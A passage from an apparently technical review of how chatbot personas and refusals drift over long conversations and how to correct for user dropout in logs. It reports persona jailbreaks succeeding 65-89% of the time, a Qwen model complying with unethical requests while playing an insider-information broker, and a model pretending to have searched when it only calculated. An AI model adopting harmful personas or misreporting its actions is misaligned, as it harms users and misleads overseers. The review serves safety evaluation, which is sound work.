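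2. An automated judge identified the replies in which the model had not taken on the character, and they discarded these.
3. They averaged the model's activations over the remaining replies for each character. They did the same for 1,200 replies that the model gave as itself.
4. They subtracted one average from the other:

Assistant Axis = average activation as the default assistant − average activation across the characters

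A reply's score is its position along this axis, with higher scores closer to the default assistant. Both averages come from the same questions, so topic differences largely cancel out when researchers construct the axis, but not when they compare replies from different conversations. A reply about grief might score lower than one about code partly because of its subject.

Position on the axis affects safety. Jailbreaks that assigned a harmful persona succeeded 65% to 89% of the time. Keeping the activations from moving too far from the assistant end cut harmful replies by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, without lowering scores on tests of other abilities.

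To see how the score changes over a conversation, Lu and colleagues had three other language models simulate users who wanted help with coding, help with writing, emotional support or a philosophical discussion about AI. Each simulator held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each topic with each of the three tested models, which had no system prompt. The tested models stayed close to their default in coding and writing conversations but moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones. All three showed this pattern with every simulator, so it isn't specific to one simulator.

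### How a change of topics can look like drift

Like the refusal rate of an unchanging model, a pooled persona score can fall because the mix of conversations changes, even if the score stays the same within each topic. In the invented example below, a company averages scores over all its traffic, which consists of coding and therapy conversations:

| | Turn 2 | Turn 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy conversations, as a share of those still running | 20% | 70% |
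| Score in coding conversations | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Score in therapy conversations | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Pooled score | 0.84 | 0.69 |

The pooled score falls by 0.15, although neither kind of conversation has changed. This could happen if people who want help with code leave once the code works, while people in distress keep talking. The score would fall by the same amount if users stayed but moved from coding to personal problems.

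Lu and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting each topic separately, so a shift from coding to therapy can't explain why the score falls within the therapy conversations. However, the mix of messages can also change within a topic. For example, someone might begin a therapy conversation by asking how to sleep better and end it by describing despair.

In Lu and colleagues' analysis of user messages, the content of the latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Technical questions and practical requests kept models near their default. Emotional disclosures, requests to write in a particular voice and pressure on the model to describe its inner experience moved them away. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message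 and not on where it was before. However, the analysis seems to have pooled all four topics, so part of its accuracy may come from broad differences between topics, such as coding and therapy.

In one of their conversations, Qwen moved back towards its default as the conversation grew longer. The first message told it to play a broker of insider information, and it went along with several unethical requests. After the user asked for a series of ordinary explanations, its score returned to the normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. This is only one example, but it is the opposite of what would happen if the safeguard weakened with length.

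Survivorship might still affect the published curves, because each point includes only the conversations that reached that turn, and a turn was plotted if at least ten did. The 1,200 conversations per model contained about 15,000 user messages, or 12.5 each on average, so some must have ended before the limit of 15. Plotting only the conversations that reached turn 15 would show how much the shorter ones affect the curves.

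Topic, and especially the content of the latest message, best explains the results. Length alone can't explain them, because coding conversations with the same turn limit showed little drift. It is unclear whether the earlier conversation also contributes, because there are no replies to the same late messages sent without it.

### Replayed coding sessions

Ding and colleagues did find drift in coding conversations, some of them far longer. They collected 57 sessions in which people worked with AI agents that can edit files and run commands. For their main test, they took a 1,242-turn session with Claude and replayed parts of it to 23 models from ten organizations. At 12 points in the session, they branched off to ask the model about itself, for instance what its favourite programming language was. A judge gave 3 points to a typical assistant's answer, such as one that disclaimed any preferences,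 and 0 to an answer that simply named a favourite.

They compared these answers with answers after meaningless filler text that had the same number of characters and the same turn structure:

drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

The gap was at least 0.30 points in 17 of the 23 models. Among the 22 models that Ding and colleagues tested at all 12 measurement points, it ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nemotron Super 120B. Neither the developer nor whether a model was built for reasoning predicted the size of the gap. Claude Opus 4.1 had a gap of −0.05, which they consider an important unexplained exception. But Opus scored only 0.88 after the filler, so it had less room to fall than Haiku, which scored 2.23.

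A preference for Python is harmless, and the size of the gap depends on the judge. In a larger test with Claude Sonnet 5 and all 57 sessions, the average gap was about 0.17 with the main judge, but ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judges. Some evidence doesn't depend on a judge. When Ding and colleagues asked four Claude models for a single command with no introduction, replies were typically 1.5 to 10 times as long after a real session as after filler. The gap also varies widely among newer models. In September 2026, it was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

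Most of the drift in these sessions appeared very early, so their length probably doesn't explain the contrast with the stable coding conversations in *The Assistant Axis*. The table shows the gap at different points for the four Claude models in the main test. A step is a single message from the user or the agent, and the whole session had 9,643 steps.

| Drift gap | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 25 | Step 100 | Step 1,000 |
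|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.24 | 0.12 |

Across all 57 sessions, the gap was slightly smaller in the last third than in the first. The main runs seem to have used a window of about 30,000 characters, so the window contained different text at later points but not much more of it. A check with full histories gave similar results.

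The difference in questions probably explains more of the contrast. Lu and colleagues scored replies to requests for help with code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask about the model itself. Lu and colleagues also found that questions about the model itself moved models away from their default persona.

Compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of a long session with a summary, made little difference. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.02). The measurements could have missed a brief recovery, because in the main session the next one came 100 steps after each compaction, and the table shows that drift can develop within 25 steps.

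Ding and colleagues caution that the main test measures how models respond to a transcript from another model. As with the borrowed replies in *DelusionEval*, a model may continue in Claude's voice, and nobody has yet tested whether the 23 models would drift in sessions they wrote themselves. Two results suggest that the general style of the text causes the drift. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones produced about the same drift as the original, so the particular history didn't matter. Sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced about twice as much drift in the same model as sessions from OpenAI's Codex, though the two groups of users may have worked on different tasks.

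The replayed voice and style therefore best explain the gap between real sessions and filler. Length may still have a separate effect, because filler alone also lowered Sonnet 5's score. The model scored 0.68 points lower after a real session than with no history, but only 0.20 points lower than after filler, so filler alone lowered the score by about 0.48 points, more than twice the additional effect of the real content. It is unclear whether the filler's effect came from the amount of text or from its strangeness.

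A short reminder restored the score almost completely, from 1.54 to 2.91 in Sonnet 5. But the reminder included a statement that the model has no aesthetic preferences, which is nearly the answer the judge was scoring for. Unrelated exchanges with the same structure, such as one about unit conversions, also raised the score, to between 1.90 and 2.16, so part of the recovery came from interrupting the session, almost regardless of the content.

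### How models influence each other

The partner's effect is easier to see when the topic stays the same. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and style, then subtracted the average for that topic's replies.

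Models that debated themselves began with similar replies but gradually developed their own styles. Ko and Geiping call these styles attractors, stable patterns into which conversations settle. The patterns also appeared when the models had no side to argue, and recurred in repeated runs.

Their numerical test of whether these patterns are separate is less convincing. They divided the average squared distance between one model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the first model's own replies. Every result was above 1, which they took as evidence of separation. But the distance already includes the spread:

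average squared distance between groups = squared distance between their centres + spread of group A + spread of group B

The result would therefore exceed 1 even if the two groups had the same centre. The plots, which show the models' paths moving apart, are better evidence.

When two different models debated, Ko and Geiping measured how far each moved towards its partner's usual style. This pull is 0 if the model didn't move towards that style and 1 if it moved the full distance. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average pull, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, at 0.67.

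These numbers are also hard to interpret because regression to the mean can produce a positive pull even when neither model influences the other. Suppose two models behave identically and all their final replies are random draws from the same range. The reply used as a model's starting point will usually be some distance from the average, so its partner's reply and its own new reply will both tend to lie back toward the average. The average pull would then be about 0.5. A better baseline would be the pull calculated from a second debate in which the model again faced a copy of itself.

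The changes in style are stronger evidence that partners matter. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself more than any other model, and its partners began to do so more than they had with copies of themselves. Models that often flattered their partners also received more flattery in return. But a model's opinions didn't always change along with its style. Grok 4.1, for example, kept a strongly supportive stance even as its replies became more like its partner's in style.

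In these debates, the partner best explains why the same model behaves differently at the same turn on the same topic. Length may give the partner's influence time to build up, but the study didn't use neutral text to test whether length has an effect of its own. The results also suggest that some of the drift in the experiment with two copies of Llama may be a style that Llama develops when it talks to itself, which wouldn't necessarily appear with a human user.

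### Repeating the persona

Length is a more plausible cause of the drift observed in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B play a student with ADHD symptoms who tells a friend about the school day. DeepSeek also played the friend, with instructions to listen, ask questions and keep the conversation on lectures, group work and homework. Because the friend had these instructions and all 1,200 conversations ran for 14 turns, neither a large change of topic nor dropout can explain the results.

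After every two turns, four automated judges rated 18 symptoms using only the latest messages, for a total between 0 and 54. Without a reminder, the average total fell from 27.5 to 7.6. This may overstate the loss of character, because a student who has already described forgetting homework has less reason to mention it again, and a judge who sees only the latest two turns would then count fewer symptoms. Leins and colleagues also chose versions of the persona that had drifted in earlier research, so the size of the decline isn't typical of all personas.

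They then tested whether and when repeating the persona instructions helps. They added a reminder after turns 4, 8 and 12 in some conversations, and whenever the score had moved too far from its starting level in others. Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply.

| Reminder | Timing | Final score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences referring to the persona | Fixed | 10.9 | 22% |
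| Two sentences referring to the persona | When the score drifted | 10.6 | 27% |
| The full persona again | Fixed | 13.2 | 35% |
| The full persona again | When the score drifted | 12.9 | 38% |
| New instructions about specific symptoms | When the score drifted | 18.9 | 87% |

Reminders triggered by drift worked no better overall than reminders on a fixed schedule, although there were typically four or five of them instead of three. One reason may be that they always came after the character had slipped. The symptom-specific instructions worked best, but another model wrote them using the same 18 ratings that determined the final score. They may have helped the model display the listed symptoms more than play the student convincingly.

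On the fixed schedule, scores held roughly steady in intervals with a reminder and fell by about five points on average in those without one. That average includes the early turns, when scores were falling anyway, but the pattern suggests that models could still play the character and did so less when its description was far back in the text. The growing length of the conversation is therefore the best available explanation, but several things increase with it, including the token count, the distance from the system prompt and the number of replies in which the character has already begun to fade. Leins and colleagues didn't vary these separately, which a length-matched design would do.

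## Estimating change from logs of real conversations

In the persona experiments, researchers could keep every conversation going for a set number of turns, but a company studying its own chat logs can't, because its users decide when to stop. In the worked example with 1,000 conversations, where every request is harmful and the model never changes, 260 users leave after the first turn. The log doesn't show what they would have asked next or how the model would have replied. To draw a conclusion about all 1,000 conversations at turn 2, researchers must make an assumption about those 260 or accept a range of answers.

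Some of the turns missing from a log may be undefined rather than unrecorded. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, considers a randomized trial of a drug's effect on quality of life in which some patients die. Patients who skip an appointment have a quality of life that nobody recorded, but patients who have died have none. A user who loses the connection resembles the patient who skipped an appointment, while a user who leaves with the problem solved is closer to the patient who died, because no further request was coming.

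The right correction therefore depends on the question. *Accommodating informative dropout and death* notes that some statistical models implicitly fill in values after death, so they describe an "immortal cohort". Similarly, an estimate of the refusal rate at turn 10 for all 1,000 conversations describes users who never leave. This estimate helps show whether the model changes, because the mix of conversations stays the same. An operator who only wants to know the share of actual replies at turn 10 that are refusals can use the plain rate, 49.5% in the example, without correction. *Methods for handling longitudinal outcome processes truncated by dropout and death* similarly estimates average lung function among Swedish twins aged 80 or older who are still alive at each visit.

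### What random assignment can answer

Because users and chatbots produce a conversation jointly, researchers can assign only parts of it. Fresh and Shin work out which causal questions random assignment can answer in this situation. Applied to chatbots, their distinctions look like this:

| Question | Does random assignment answer it? |
|---|---|
| What happens if users get one model or system prompt instead of another? | Yes |
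| What difference does the chatbot's opening message make? | Yes, if researchers randomize that message |
| What difference does a refusal at turn 5 make? | Only if researchers randomize the reply at turn 5 |
| What difference does a hostile conversation make? | Not without further assumptions |
| What difference do 50 turns make instead of 5? | Not without further assumptions |

Conversation length is in the last row because users partly choose it. Two people using the same chatbot may talk for very different lengths of time, and whatever makes one of them stay longer may also affect the chatbot's replies.

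Fresh and Shin's outcome is an attitude that researchers measure after the conversation, however long it lasted, but a refusal at turn 10 can occur only if the conversation gets that far. An operator who randomly assigns users to two models can therefore compare the share of all conversations with at least one unsafe reply without correcting for dropout, but needs to correct for it when comparing refusal rates at turn 10.

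Estimating the effect of a message in the middle of a logged conversation requires two more assumptions. First, nothing unrecorded may influence both the message and the outcome once researchers account for the history. Second, each message under comparison must have some chance of following each history. Almost every long history occurs only once, so researchers would have to group histories by features such as topic or tone. Broad groups provide more comparisons but combine conversations that differ. Fresh and Shin's alternative is to randomize the chatbot's message at a chosen turn, which gives the message's effect for the histories where researchers intervene.

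### Weighting the conversations that remain

Inverse-probability weighting makes each remaining conversation stand in for similar ones that ended. If seven in ten conversations of some kind continue, each of the seven counts as 1/0.7, or about 1.43 conversations. Over several turns, the chances multiply:

weight at turn t = 1 ÷ (chance of continuing after turn 1 × … × chance of continuing after turn t − 1)

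weighted refusal rate = sum of the weights of refused requests ÷ sum of all weights

In the worked example, 70% of users continue after a refusal and 80% after an answer, which gives these figures for turn 2:

| Reply at turn 1 | Conversations that continue | Refusals at turn 2 | Weight | Weighted conversations | Weighted refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 420 of 600 | 315 | 1/0.7 | 600 | 450 |
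| Answer | 320 of 400 | 120 | 1/0.8 | 400 | 150 |
| Total | 740 of 1,000 | 435 | – | 1,000 | 600 |

The raw refusal rate is 58.8% (435 of 740), and the weighted rate is 60%, which matches the true rate. Horvitz and Thompson proposed the weighting method for surveys, and *Attention‐deficit hyperactivity disorder symptoms and brain morphology* describes how medical researchers adapted it for participants who leave a study.

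Weighting works here because only the latest reply affects whether a user leaves, and the log records that reply. Suppose instead that replies have no effect on whether users continue, but users with more obviously harmful requests continue 71% of the time and the others 77%. Again 740 conversations remain, with a raw refusal rate of 58.8%. A researcher who records only the replies would find that 72.5% of users continue after a refusal and 76.25% after an answer. Weights based on those figures give a refusal rate of 59.2%, which removes only about a third of the bias. If the researcher had also recorded how obviously harmful each request was, weights based on that would have removed all of it.

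*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) shows a similar shortfall in a case where the true value is known. It examines the bias that arises when tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers include only correctly answered problems. Measured faithfulness was 50.7% across all problems and about 58% among those the model got right. Weighting by the number of steps in each problem lowered the second figure to 56.4%, which closed 23% of the gap. A more flexible version closed 34%. The correction fell short because the number of steps didn't capture most of the difference between the selected problems and the rest, not because of a few extreme cases, since no weight was above 3.83.

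A researcher who doesn't know the true answer can't easily tell whether weighting has worked. *Missing data approaches in longitudinal studies of aging* found that weighted results were close to those from an analysis that left out people who had dropped out. Dropout may have been unrelated to health, or the study may not have measured the reasons people left.

The correction can still change a conclusion. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, had people talk with a model that argued against their conspiracy theories about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. In a follow-up about a month later, these participants scored 3.33 points lower than the control groups on a 0-to-100 scale of belief in other conspiracy theories. Weighting for who returned reduced the difference to 2.34 points, no longer distinguishable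 from zero. In a similar experiment about an attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, weighting barely changed the follow-up results. Costello and colleagues could use beliefs measured before and after the conversation to predict who would return. Chat logs rarely include comparable measurements, so researchers have to use the text of the requests instead.

Weighting also breaks down when few conversations remain. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted conversations that would give about the same precision:

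effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

In the main version of the example, the 71 conversations that reach turn 10 have an effective sample size of about 61 after weighting. If half of users leave after each refusal, about 25 conversations reach turn 10, and their weights can range from 7 for a conversation with nine answers to 512 for one with nine refusals. Their effective sample size is only about five. On average, fewer than two of them come from the half in which the model refuses 90% of requests, and they have to represent 500 conversations. About one log in five would have none of these at turn 10, and weighting could not correct for their absence.

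### Comparing turns within the same conversation

Another approach compares each conversation only with itself. Statisticians give every conversation its own baseline, which they call a fixed effect:

refusal at turn t of conversation c = baseline of c + effect of turn t + chance variation

Anything that stays the same throughout a conversation, such as a user's lasting intentions, cancels out. The researcher doesn't need to record it or even know what it is, which is a great advantage over weighting.

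However, fixed effects don't remove dropout caused by the replies themselves. In the worked example, users are more likely to leave after a refusal, so refusals are especially common at the last turn:

| Refusal rate | Turns after which the user continues | Last turn |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a true rate of 30% | 27.3% | 39.1% |
| Conversations with a true rate of 90% | 88.7% | 93.1% |

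A comparison within conversations would show the model becoming stricter, because the last turn is always the latest one in its conversation. The pooled curve from the same log shows it becoming more lenient, although the model never changes. Leaving out every last turn would give a flat line in this example, but at 27.3% instead of 30%. This correction would not work if users left only after several refusals in a row.

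A panel of only the long logged conversations has the same flaw. It resembles an experiment's fixed panel, but users decided which conversations would reach turn 10, partly in response to the replies. If half of users leave after each refusal, the conversations that reach turn 10 have a refusal rate of about 25% at each of the first nine turns. The rate rises to 34% at turn 10 because a refusal there counts even if the user then leaves. The true rate for all 1,000 conversations is 60% at every turn.

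Fixed effects still help measure how much of a pattern comes from lasting differences. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin studied whether users who question one answer go on to question the next. They analyzed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot reply and the user's next message from ShareChat and WildChat. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. An automated classifier labeled 28.7% of those responses as scrutiny, Biswas and Lin's term for asking for evidence or disputing the answer.

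| Comparison | Change in the chance of scrutiny if the user scrutinized the previous answer |
|---|---|
| All conversations pooled | +25.5 points |
| Within conversations | −2.9 points |
| Within conversations, at least 5 exchanges | Near zero |
| Within conversations, at least 8 exchanges | +2.7 points |
| Within conversations, at least 10 exchanges | +3.9 points |
| At least 5 exchanges, with a correction for short conversations | +7.6 points |

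In the pooled data, users disputed an answer 24.6 percentage points more often after disputing the previous one than after accepting it. This does not show by itself that one doubtful answer makes users suspicious of the next, because the pattern mainly reflects differences in how much questioning each conversation contains. Most of it disappears within conversations, and 18.3 points of the gap remained when the messages within each conversation were shuffled into random order.

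The negative estimate is probably an artefact of short conversations. A conversation might have six user messages in random order, two of which are challenges. After a challenge, only one of the other five messages is a challenge, so the chance that the next one is a challenge is 20%. After any other message, it is 40%. Comparing messages within this conversation would therefore make a challenge appear to lower the chance of another by 20 percentage points, even though the order is random. With ten messages, the error shrinks to 11 percentage points.

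Biswas and Lin corrected for this by also estimating the effect in each half of every conversation, where the bias is larger, and extrapolating:

corrected estimate = 2 × estimate from whole conversations − average of the estimates from the two halves

The halves can contain as few as two or three exchanges, so the corrected figure of 7.6 points is uncertain. Keeping only longer conversations also reduces the bias, but the people who have them may not be typical users. The table seems to support an effect of roughly 3 to 8 points, compared with 25.5 in the pooled data.

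The study can't measure scrutiny by users who left, because it includes only replies that a user answered. Someone who distrusted an answer and checked it elsewhere doesn't count as having questioned it. Requests also change during a conversation, and fixed effects can't remove that change. For example, users were about twice as likely to challenge a reply, relative to accepting it, when it contained a refusal.

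### Bounds without assumptions

Researchers can also report the full range of refusal rates compatible with the log, using the same best-case and worst-case calculation as for missing runs in an experiment. At turn 2 of the example, the refusal rate for the whole group is 43.5% (435 of 1,000) if the model would have refused none of the 260 missing requests, and 69.5% (695 of 1,000) if it would have refused them all. By turn 10, when 93% of the conversations have ended, the rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 96%. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) cites papers by the economist Charles Manski from 1989 and 1990 as earlier work on bounds of this kind.

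This wide range reflects how little the log alone can show about turn 10, but a modest assumption can narrow it considerably. Suppose the model would have refused at least as often in the conversations that ended as in those that continued. The refusal rate must then lie between 58.8% and 69.5% at turn 2, and between 49.5% and 96% at turn 10. The decline in the log, from 60% to 49.5%, is then the largest possible. The evidence in *RAW* that refusals often cause users to leave makes this assumption plausible for some products, but not for those where users stay to retry.

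### Comparing two models when users leave at different rates

Companies often need to know which of two models is safer late in a conversation, even if they can't estimate either model's rate for the whole group. Suppose an operator randomly assigns 1,000 users to the model in the example and another 1,000 to a lenient model that refuses half as often, 45% of the time for one half of the users and 15% for the other. 740 users reach turn 2 with the strict model and 770 with the lenient one. The lenient model refuses 229 of those 770 users at turn 2.

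Lee's 2009 study of a job training programme had the same problem, as *Nonparametric Estimation of Truncated Conditional Expectation Functions* (2021) explains. Only people with jobs have wages, and training may affect who finds a job, so employed people in the training and control groups are not comparable even though a lottery assigned the training. Lee's solution depends mainly on monotonicity, the assumption that training affects employment in only one direction. In this case, it may help some people find work but keeps nobody out of it.

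For the chatbots, monotonicity means that everyone who would continue with the strict model would also continue with the lenient one. The lenient group then contains 30 extra users who have no counterpart in the strict group. Nobody knows which 30, so the researcher removes them in the two most extreme ways:

- If all 30 met a refusal, the lenient model's rate among the rest is 199 of 740, or 26.9%.
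- If all 30 got an answer, it is 229 of 740, or 30.9%.

The strict model's refusal rate is 58.8%, so among users who would reach turn 2 with either model, it refuses 28 to 32 percentage points more often. At turn 10, the same method gives a difference of about 12 to 49 points. That range is wide, but it is enough to tell which model is stricter, unlike the bounds without assumptions.

Costello and colleagues applied Lee's method to conversations with a chatbot. In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit during the conversation that challenged their beliefs, three quit during a chat about cats and dogs, and none quit while reading a list of facts. The main analysis included the people who quit by assuming their beliefs would not have changed. The Lee bounds for every significant effect excluded zero. Once sampling error was taken into account, however, the bounds for the comparisons with the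 list of facts included zero, so selective dropout might explain those results. In the larger Kirk experiment, the bounds for every significant effect excluded zero even with sampling error taken into account.

Monotonicity is doubtful for chatbots. After a refusal, some users leave while others retry, so a persistent user might stay longer with the strict model and leave the lenient one as soon as it answers. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) weakens the assumption so that only a chosen minimum share of people must follow the expected direction. A share of 100% gives Lee's original bounds, and lower shares give wider ones. In an example where the true effect is zero and monotonicity fails, the original bounds wrongly exclude zero, while the relaxed bounds run from −0.04 to 1.53. Information collected before random assignment can narrow the bounds. In the applications in *Generalized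 Lee Bounds*, ordinary Lee bounds were too wide to show the direction of the effect, but bounds that used this information narrowed almost to a single value. A user's first message could serve the same purpose, because the user writes it before seeing any reply.

Lee bounds describe only the users who would continue with either model. Comparing outcomes within such a group is called principal stratification, and Rubin applies it to the quality-of-life trial, where the relevant patients are those who would survive with or without the drug. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* sets out four groups, which in the chatbot example have these sizes at turn 2:

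| Users who would reach turn 2 | Number per 1,000, assuming monotonicity |
|---|---|
| With either model | 740 |
| Only with the lenient model | 30 |
| Only with the strict model | 0 |
| With neither | 230 |

The comparison is fair because the same kinds of people are on both sides, but nobody can tell which individuals they are. A user who reaches turn 2 with the lenient model might belong to either of the first two groups. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* adds that the group being compared may be tiny or empty, which makes it a weak basis for decisions, and that the estimates need assumptions no experiment could disprove. At turn 10, only about 7% of users in the example would continue with either model. A developer might care more about the other 93%, particularly if the strict model drove some of them away when they needed help.

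### Simulating conversations that nobody leaves

The g-formula estimates the same quantity as weighting but uses a different method. James Robins introduced it in 1986 for studies of workers exposed to hazards over many years. Unhealthy workers tend to leave such jobs early, so those with the longest exposure can look the healthiest, much as the longest conversations can seem to have the fewest refusals.

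Weighting requires a model of who leaves, whereas the g-formula requires a model of what happens at each turn among those who stay. In the worked example, the calculation for turn 2 is:

1. Take the first replies in all 1,000 conversations, of which 60% are refusals and 40% are answers.
2. Find the refusal rate at turn 2 among conversations that continued. It is 75% after a refusal (315 of 420) and 37.5% after an answer (120 of 320).
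3. Combine these rates in the original proportions:

0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 37.5% = 60%

The raw rate of 58.8% averages the same two rates but gives too little weight to conversations that began with a refusal. Longer conversations have too many possible histories to list. *G-formula with multiple imputation for causal inference with incomplete data* describes the usual solution, which is to fit a statistical model for each changing variable and then simulate many complete histories.

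The g-formula needs essentially the same assumptions as weighting, according to *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*. In particular, the log must record everything that affects both leaving and later refusals. If users leave because of an unrecorded motive that also affects later refusals, both methods fail, so agreement between them is not evidence that no such motive exists.

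This approach lets researchers simulate other policies as well as the actual one. *The effects of hypothetical behavioral interventions on the 13-year incidence of overweight/obesity*, for example, compares children's risk under limits on screen time with their risk under their natural behaviour. An operator could similarly simulate a model that never refuses. The operator could also check the simulation by running it with the actual policy and dropout included, because the results should match the log.

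Researchers don't need a statistical model of a chatbot's replies because they can run the language model itself. They still need a simulated user to model what a real user would say next. A simulated user trained on logs learns only from people who stayed, so it may continue a conversation smoothly after the point where a real user would have had nothing more to ask.

### How different the missing conversations would have to be

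Sensitivity analysis asks how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. For a refusal curve, the uncertain quantity is the gap between the refusal rate that the ended conversations would have had and the rate in those that remain:

rate for all conversations = observed rate + share that ended × gap

At turn 10 of the example, this is 49.5% + 0.93 × gap. A gap of about 11 points would bring the rate back to 60% and eliminate the decline. The researcher can use the first turn to judge whether a gap that large is plausible, because every conversation has a first turn. Conversations that ended before turn 10 had a refusal rate of about 61% at turn 1, compared with 47% for those that reached turn 10. Since the two groups differed by 14 points at the start, a gap of 11 points at turn 10 is plausible, and the log gives little reason to think that the model changed.

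If it would take a gap of 60 points to make the decline disappear, selection would be a much less convincing explanation. The gap at turn 1 is only a rough benchmark, because it reflects how refusals affect whether users leave as well as lasting differences between conversations.

Other assumptions can be treated the same way. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* recommends plotting the bounds for several degrees of monotonicity to see when they begin to include zero. Costello and colleagues assumed that people who quit would not have changed their minds, which is only one such scenario. Testing a range of scenarios is more informative, if researchers choose the range before seeing which scenarios preserve the result.

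### Replaying a weighted sample of logged histories

Most of these difficulties arise because the log contains only the model's replies to whatever users happened to ask. If researchers still have access to the model, they can combine real histories with controlled questions:

1. At each length, draw a random sample from all the conversations that reached it, including those that ended there.
2. Replay each history to the model and add the same fixed probes, then repeat the probes with no history.
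3. Weight each history by the number of logged conversations it represents.

A user who left at turn 3 can't affect the result at turn 3, because the researcher asks the next question. In the worked example, the model would refuse the same share of probes at every length, so the false decline would disappear. Cutting long histories at several shorter lengths would also show when any real change begins.

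The weights are simpler than those for dropout because the researcher sets the sampling rates and therefore knows them exactly:

weight = conversations that reached the length ÷ histories sampled at that length

Equal samples at turns 1, 5 and 10 are efficient for studying rare long conversations but don't represent ordinary use. If the model fails on 2%, 4% and 10% of probes at those turns, the simple average is 5.3%, but the average weighted by the 1,000, 303 and 71 conversations that reach each turn is 2.9%.

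Tannenbaum (2026), in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, used a small version of this design to measure how much earlier turns affect a model's answers. Tannenbaum sampled 180 of 1,928 eligible conversations, deliberately including different lengths, with half from a commercial log and half from PRISM, a public dataset. GPT-5.4-mini answered the user's final message once with the full history and once without it, and an automated judge decided whether the answers differed enough to change what the user would do. The answers differed that much in 53.3% of the sample, but in 44.7% after weighting to the eligible conversations (95% interval 33.8% to 56.1%). The weighted figure is lower because history changed the answers more often in the commercial log, which made up half of the sample but only 28% of the eligible conversations.

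The study can't show whether safety changes. It excluded self-harm, dangerous requests and high-stakes medical questions, and it used each user's last message, which often makes no sense alone. It also generated only one answer per condition. Two answers to an identical prompt can differ, so some of the 44.7% may be due to chance. Generating a second answer with the full history would have shown how much. Chance is less likely to explain the difference in satisfaction scores, which averaged 3.80 with the full history and 3.31 without it, on a scale from 0 to 4.

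OpenAI has used replay on a much larger scale to predict how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They sampled user messages at random, kept the conversation up to that point and had the new model write the next reply. Among types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the types where they could compare it with OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time and those tests were right 54% of the time.

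The histories in this method come from conversations with an older model, which influenced which users stayed and what they said. If the new model refuses more often, different users will reach turn 10. Williams and colleagues estimated the effect of this mismatch by having GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own users and from GPT-5.2's users. The difference in histories alone changed the predicted rates by a factor of at most about 2.5. The largest errors came from differences between the test software and the live product. For instance, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a fault in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, but the actual rate was 35.2. An older model's histories may therefore be good enough for comparing similar models, but the error could be larger if the models' refusal rates are very different.

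Williams and colleagues reported overall rates, not rates by turn. Because they sampled messages, a conversation with 20 turns was 20 times as likely to be sampled as a conversation with one. Sampling messages is appropriate for estimating the share of all replies that are unsafe, but not the share of users who receive an unsafe reply. To study the effect of conversation length, they could have drawn a separate sample at each turn and used fixed probes alongside the users' own messages.

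Outside researchers can try the same approach with public logs. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 WildChat conversations instead of recent ChatGPT traffic, their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, up from 1.75. WildChat is older, but they also sampled it differently, replacing only the last reply in each conversation. Last replies are unusual when replies affect whether users leave, so sampling from every turn might have given more accurate predictions.

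Even a random sample of one million conversations is unlikely to include a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. The same approach would suit very long conversations, which are rare but central to the claim that safeguards weaken with length.

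## Counting, judging and reporting results by turn

A thousand scored replies give a less precise refusal rate if they come from 100 conversations than if they come from 1,000. Replies in the same conversation tend to resemble each other, partly because conversations differ in ways that persist from turn to turn and partly because each reply becomes part of the context for the next. Treating every reply as independent therefore usually makes the reported margin of error too small.

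Suppose that a model refuses 90% of requests in half of all conversations and 30% in the other half, as in the earlier example, and that researchers score ten replies from each of 100 conversations. Any two replies from the same conversation then have a correlation of 0.375, and the 1,000 replies are worth:

1,000 ÷ (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.375) ≈ 229 independent replies

The standard error, which is roughly how far an estimate typically lies from the true value, is therefore 3.2 percentage points instead of 1.5.

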